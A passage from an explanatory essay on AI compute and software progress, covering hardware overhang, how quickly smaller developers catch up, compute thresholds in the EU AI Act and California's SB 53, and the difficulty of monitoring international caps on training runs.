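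The assumption about cost is the weak point, because Anthropic has to buy extra chips or take them from training and from paying customers, and each further chip may cost more than the last. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, reports that AI's part of the joint gain would reach 80% only if the cost of an extra unit of compute rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling. The formula gives the same result, since research compute would then grow only as K^0.3. Tadepalli also considers whether Anthropic might have been unable to move its chips quickly enough, but doubts it because leading companies constantly review such decisions.

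Some of the dispute is about how to divide credit between AI and compute. METR may have credited AI with the effect of extra compute that Anthropic would not have bought without AI. The two inputs worked together, so the share credited to each again depends on which one the analyst counts first.

Tadepalli's accounting is the useful one for a forecast in which research compute stops growing. If AI makes researchers four times as productive, research goes four times as fast when compute rises to match, but only 2.1 times as fast when it doesn't. He concludes that his argument favours regulations that restrict research compute. His accounting also makes the proportional rule of Whitfill, Snodin and Becker look better than METR's headline suggests, because compute would still be responsible for much of the gain that seems to come from AI labour.

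The size of the effect depends on how much Anthropic's research compute grew, which can't be determined from the public evidence. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how they allocate their compute, and gives Anthropic's own figures for one point in time. A series of such reports would test Tadepalli's assumption directly, because if it holds, research compute should have risen about as much as researchers' productivity.

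### Hardware that arrives before the method

In the opposite case, computation keeps growing while a necessary idea is missing. When someone finds the idea, far more computation may be available than the new method needs, a situation known as hardware overhang. Chess is a small example. Modern software running on a mid-1990s desktop computer could have matched the world champion about ten years before desktop machines did.

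*Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity* (Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg, 2010) considers what would happen if the software for human-level AI proved harder to develop than the hardware. Human-level AI would then arrive later than in many forecasts of the time, which assumed it would follow soon after computers matched the brain's computing power. But its effects would spread faster, because the hardware to run it would by then be cheap and plentiful.

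For a rough estimate of the effect, suppose a human-level system needs 10^16 operations a second, the figure Cotra used in 2020. About 31,000 H100s, enough to train GPT-6 Astra in a year, could run around 3,000 such systems at once. If the method arrived ten years later, and a dollar bought 1.4 times as much computation each year, the same money would buy enough chips to run nearly 90,000. Those systems could start work on AI research immediately, so a large overhang would also start the feedback between software and research labour with a much bigger workforce.

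The jump would be this large only if the missing idea gave almost no benefit until it was complete. Suppose a new method consists of ten improvements that together make it a thousand times as efficient as the old one. If each improvement doubles efficiency without the others, researchers adopt them one at a time and there is no thousandfold jump. If none of them helps until all ten are in place, the whole gain arrives at once.

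Developers make the gradual case more likely by adjusting their methods to every new generation of hardware. Even a small improvement saves money or wins customers, so people look for ways to use any unused potential. Most records in the NanoGPT speedrun were small steps, and Stockfish improved over many versions. An overhang can grow much larger in a field where few people work, or when everyone is pursuing the wrong approach.

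The transformer is the best candidate for an algorithmic jump in recent AI. In translation tests in 2017, it reduced the computation needed by roughly 20- to 50-fold. Training computation growing 4.3-fold a year would take two to three years to increase by that much. This is a large gain for one invention, but far from a thousandfold. The transformer's advantage kept growing after 2017 because developers built larger models, so most of the benefit arrived over several years.

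A deliberate cap on training runs could create an overhang. Suppose a law holds training compute constant for three years while the capacity available for a single run keeps growing 4.3-fold a year. When the cap ends, a developer could train with 80 times as much compute. If research compute had also kept growing and software had improved threefold a year, effective compute could jump to about 2,100 times its level before the cap. If the law had frozen research compute as well, software would have improved only 4.3-fold over the three years with β at 1, and the jump would be about 340-fold.

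Both figures are probably too high. During the cap, developers would tune their methods to the permitted size, and some of those methods would help less in a run 80 times as large. Developers would also need time to solve the engineering problems of a much bigger cluster. Chipmakers might build less capacity if nobody could use it for training, although demand for running models would still support some growth.

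## Estimating when smaller developers can reach the same level

Most forecasts give the date when the first developer will cross a threshold. Developers with smaller budgets cross it later, and the same trade-off curve gives their dates too. Suppose one company first reaches some capability with 10^26 operations, and another can afford only 10^23. The second company has to wait until better methods have cut the requirement a thousandfold. If software progress is s-fold a year, the wait in years is

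t = log(1,000) / log(s)

A developer with a thousandth of the first company's computation could reach the same level after 6.3 years if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, 3 years if they become ten times as efficient, and 1.7 years if they become 60 times as efficient. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives threefold to 60-fold as the range of published estimates. This calculation is easier than predicting when the first company will reach that level, because the first company has already shown how much computation is enough.

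Small developers usually have a budget in dollars, so they also gain from cheaper hardware. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that the computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021 (1.4-fold growth a year). The table shows the wait in years if that rate continues.

| Annual software progress | Fixed number of operations | Fixed budget in dollars | Budget doubles every year |
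|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 6.3 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| 10-fold | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| 60-fold | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

In two older examples from Pilz and colleagues, the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance fell at close to the first row's rate of 4.2-fold a year. The cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, or at least 3.8-fold a year. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, which implies a 3.2-fold fall per year.

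The 60-fold rate comes from Scher's catch-up estimate, which applies better to developers catching up than to leaders. However, followers may have to wait to learn the leader's methods. OpenAI described GPT-2's design and training in detail in 2019 but published almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. If a leader's methods take a year to spread, a developer with a fixed number of operations waits a year longer. If the leader publishes the model's parameters or someone steals them, anyone with enough hardware to run the model gets the capability without waiting for the methods or training anything.

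### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two consequences of cheaper training. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance each year, including for the largest developers.

They illustrate this with a large investor, a company with a moderate budget and an individual. As training becomes cheaper, the large investor reaches a given capability first, then the company, and eventually the individual. By then the large investor has moved well beyond it. The spread of a capability therefore doesn't mean small developers are closing the gap.

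The gap can even widen, because the largest developers keep spending more. If the leader's training compute grows 4.3-fold a year, its training runs three years from now will use about 80 times as many operations as today's. If software progress is threefold a year, a developer still limited to 10^23 operations would then need another 10.3 years to match the leader's latest model, whereas matching the leader's current model would take 6.3 years from today.

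Scale-dependent improvements strengthen the performance effect. The transformer's gain over older networks grows roughly as C^0.42, where C is training compute, so the gain from a similar method would be about 18 times as large at 10^26 operations as at 10^23. If a small developer training with 10^23 operations got a 5-fold gain, a large one training with 10^26 would get a gain of about 90-fold. The gap between them, measured by how much compute the old method would need to match each one, would grow from 1,000-fold to about 18,000-fold.

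Smaller developers catch up when better performance stops being useful. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a developer with a larger budget can gain little by improving on that.

For dangerous capabilities, the lag is the time governments and companies have to prepare. Pilz and colleagues expect large developers to encounter most such capabilities first. They could use their better models to find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. This may not work in biology, where even a much better model might not find a cure for a biological agent that a weaker one helped to design. Some specialised models also need little computation. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 operations to train, roughly a thousandth of GPT-3's total.

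### Training compute as a legal trigger

Legislators use training compute to decide which models need extra oversight, because developers can estimate it before training starts. The EU and California have both set training compute thresholds in law.

The EU's AI Act sets the threshold at 10^25 operations. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, regulators presume that a model trained with more than this has "high impact capabilities", which classifies it as a model with systemic risk. The Commission can also decide to put a model below the threshold in that category. The Act's rules on AI models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

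The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, even if the developer applies them to an earlier model. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million. A small company that reached the same capability with fewer than 10^26 operations would be below both thresholds, so those duties would not apply to it. The legislature acknowledges in its findings that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risks in the future, and that more legislation may then be needed.

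### How far a fixed number drifts

GPT-4, released in 2023, was the first model trained with more than 10^25 operations, so the EU's threshold of 10^25 roughly marked the most capable model of its time. If software progress is threefold per year, a developer could match GPT-4 three years later with about 4 × 10^23 operations. If progress is tenfold per year, 10^22 would be enough. By then, a model just under the EU's threshold could perform as well as one that would have needed 27 to 1,000 times as many operations in 2023.

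California's threshold is newer, but the same thing is already happening to it. By January 2027, fifteen months after the governor signed the bill, developers may need only 6 × 10^24 to 2.5 × 10^25 operations to reach the capability that 10^26 represented at signing. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. If the state counts operations as Anthropic does, those models are not frontier models under the law.

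The significance of a fixed compute threshold also changes as more developers can afford to reach it each year. The law firm Orrick warns in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that cheaper computation and heavier investment could bring more models over the threshold in California's law. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, the journalist Luca Bertuzzi (2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP within months.

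A regulator who wants the threshold to represent a fixed capability has to lower it as methods improve, while one who wants it to cover only the leading models has to raise it as training runs grow. If both thresholds started at 10^25 in 2023, software progress of threefold a year would lower the first to 4 × 10^23 after three years. Growth of 4.3-fold a year in training compute would raise the second to 8 × 10^26, which is close to the estimated training compute of GPT-6 Astra and about 2,100 times the first threshold.

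Both laws provide for updates but don't fully settle whether the thresholds should rise or fall. The European Commission must amend the EU threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and its text of *Recital 111* gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons to adjust it. Of these, only algorithmic improvements are a reason to lower a threshold meant to represent a capability, because more efficient hardware lets more developers afford 10^25 operations but doesn't change what a model trained with them can do.

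Political pressure has mostly been to raise the EU threshold. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher one to reduce the burden on their companies. By April 2026, the Commission had not committed to an update, and its text of the Act, current to 27 July, still sets the threshold at 10^25.

California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to change the law's definitions. Its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page invited public comments until 1 June 2026. The law requires the department to keep "frontier model" aimed at models at the frontier of development, which favours raising the compute threshold as training runs grow. A higher threshold would exempt more of the models that catch up with today's leaders.

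A trigger based on training compute works best as a first filter, combined with tests of what a model can do. The EU can do some of this through its power to designate individual models. In November 2026, California published recommendations that rely less on size. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Pachocki proposed limits on pretraining loss, which would account for better pretraining methods but miss gains from post-training.

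### Limits that have to keep falling

A drifting threshold matters more when training above it is banned. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers an international agreement that prohibits training runs above a set size. Under it, governments would move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips and check each other's compliance. They would also restrict research that weakens the limit.

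The agreement works only if training a dangerous model requires a large cluster and models trained below the limit are safe. Software progress undermines both conditions. Governments would have to lower the limit whenever a dangerous model became possible below it. Eventually, developers could train such a model on clusters too small for anyone to monitor.

Forethought cites one proposed agreement with a limit of 10^24 operations. The proposal assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. At that rate, the limit would have to fall to about 4 × 10^21 after five years to block the same capability, and one H100 at full capacity could perform that many operations in seven weeks. At tenfold a year, the limit would have to fall to 10^19, or about three hours on the same chip. No published estimate shows that progress continues at either rate down to such small training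 runs, but the example shows why Barnett expects governments to need some restrictions on research, as well as on computation, if they want to restrain AI for more than a few months.

Barnett gives no date at which monitoring would fail. For illustration, suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^27 operations with today's methods, and a group can hide some H100s and run them at full capacity for a year. The table shows how many years pass before the hidden chips are enough to reach that capability.

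| Hidden chips | Operations in a year | 3-fold progress | 10-fold | 60-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 × 10^25 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 3 × 10^24 | 5.3 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 3 × 10^22 | 9.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 |

Extending monitoring to clusters a tenth as large would gain about two years if algorithms improve threefold a year, but only one year if they improve tenfold. Barnett's clearest example of monitoring failing is a dangerous model that someone could train on a single consumer graphics chip, because governments could hardly track every such chip.

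Inspection also becomes harder as the limit falls. Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that a data centre could keep records of its chips' work to show that too little unexplained time remains for a forbidden training run. A centre with 5,000 H100s can perform about 1.5 × 10^26 operations a year. Inspectors could leave almost 7% of those operations unexplained under a limit of 10^25, but less than 1% under a limit of 10^24. Spreading training over many sites makes inspection harder still, because each site would need to do only a small part of the total.

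Barnett thinks the agreement would have to prevent anyone from training a dangerous model, because controlling its use is much harder. A leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and nobody can prove that every copy has been deleted. He also doesn't expect a reliable warning before governments lose the ability to act, so he recommends that they start tracking chips early.

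### If most gains depend on scale

Forethought argues that a fixed cap on training runs could work better than this suggests. Its figure for fixed compute is a doubling in efficiency every 13 months, rather than every 7. At that rate, a small developer would wait 10.8 years for a thousandfold gain, rather than 5.8. The wait could be even longer because today's small developers already use transformers, so they can't gain again from switching to them.

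A cap might also slow the discovery of scale-dependent methods, so governments would have less need to restrict research. Conversely, Forethought doubts plans that let training runs grow while holding back algorithmic progress, such as the AI 2040 proposal, which would allow runs of 10^32 operations by 2035. At today's scale, even a badly built transformer would easily beat an LSTM, so researchers could hardly miss a method like the transformer.

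This argument is strongest for pretraining loss, because the evidence on post-training is mostly indirect. The equal-compute comparison of GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b is a useful check because it includes post-training. At its rate of two- to fivefold a year, a thousandfold reduction would take 4.3 to 10 years. A small developer working alone might need longer, since gpt-oss-20b may have learned from larger models.

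A global cap would also remove one advantage behind the 60-fold rate, because no larger model would exist to help developers reach a new capability. The slower rates are therefore more plausible for progress beyond the present frontier under a cap. The faster rates remain relevant for matching existing models, since developers could still train on those models' output.

Even so, a government that set a limit should probably not rely on the slow rates. It could later raise a limit that turned out to be too low, but if the limit were too high and someone trained a dangerous model, lowering it would not remove the copies of that model.
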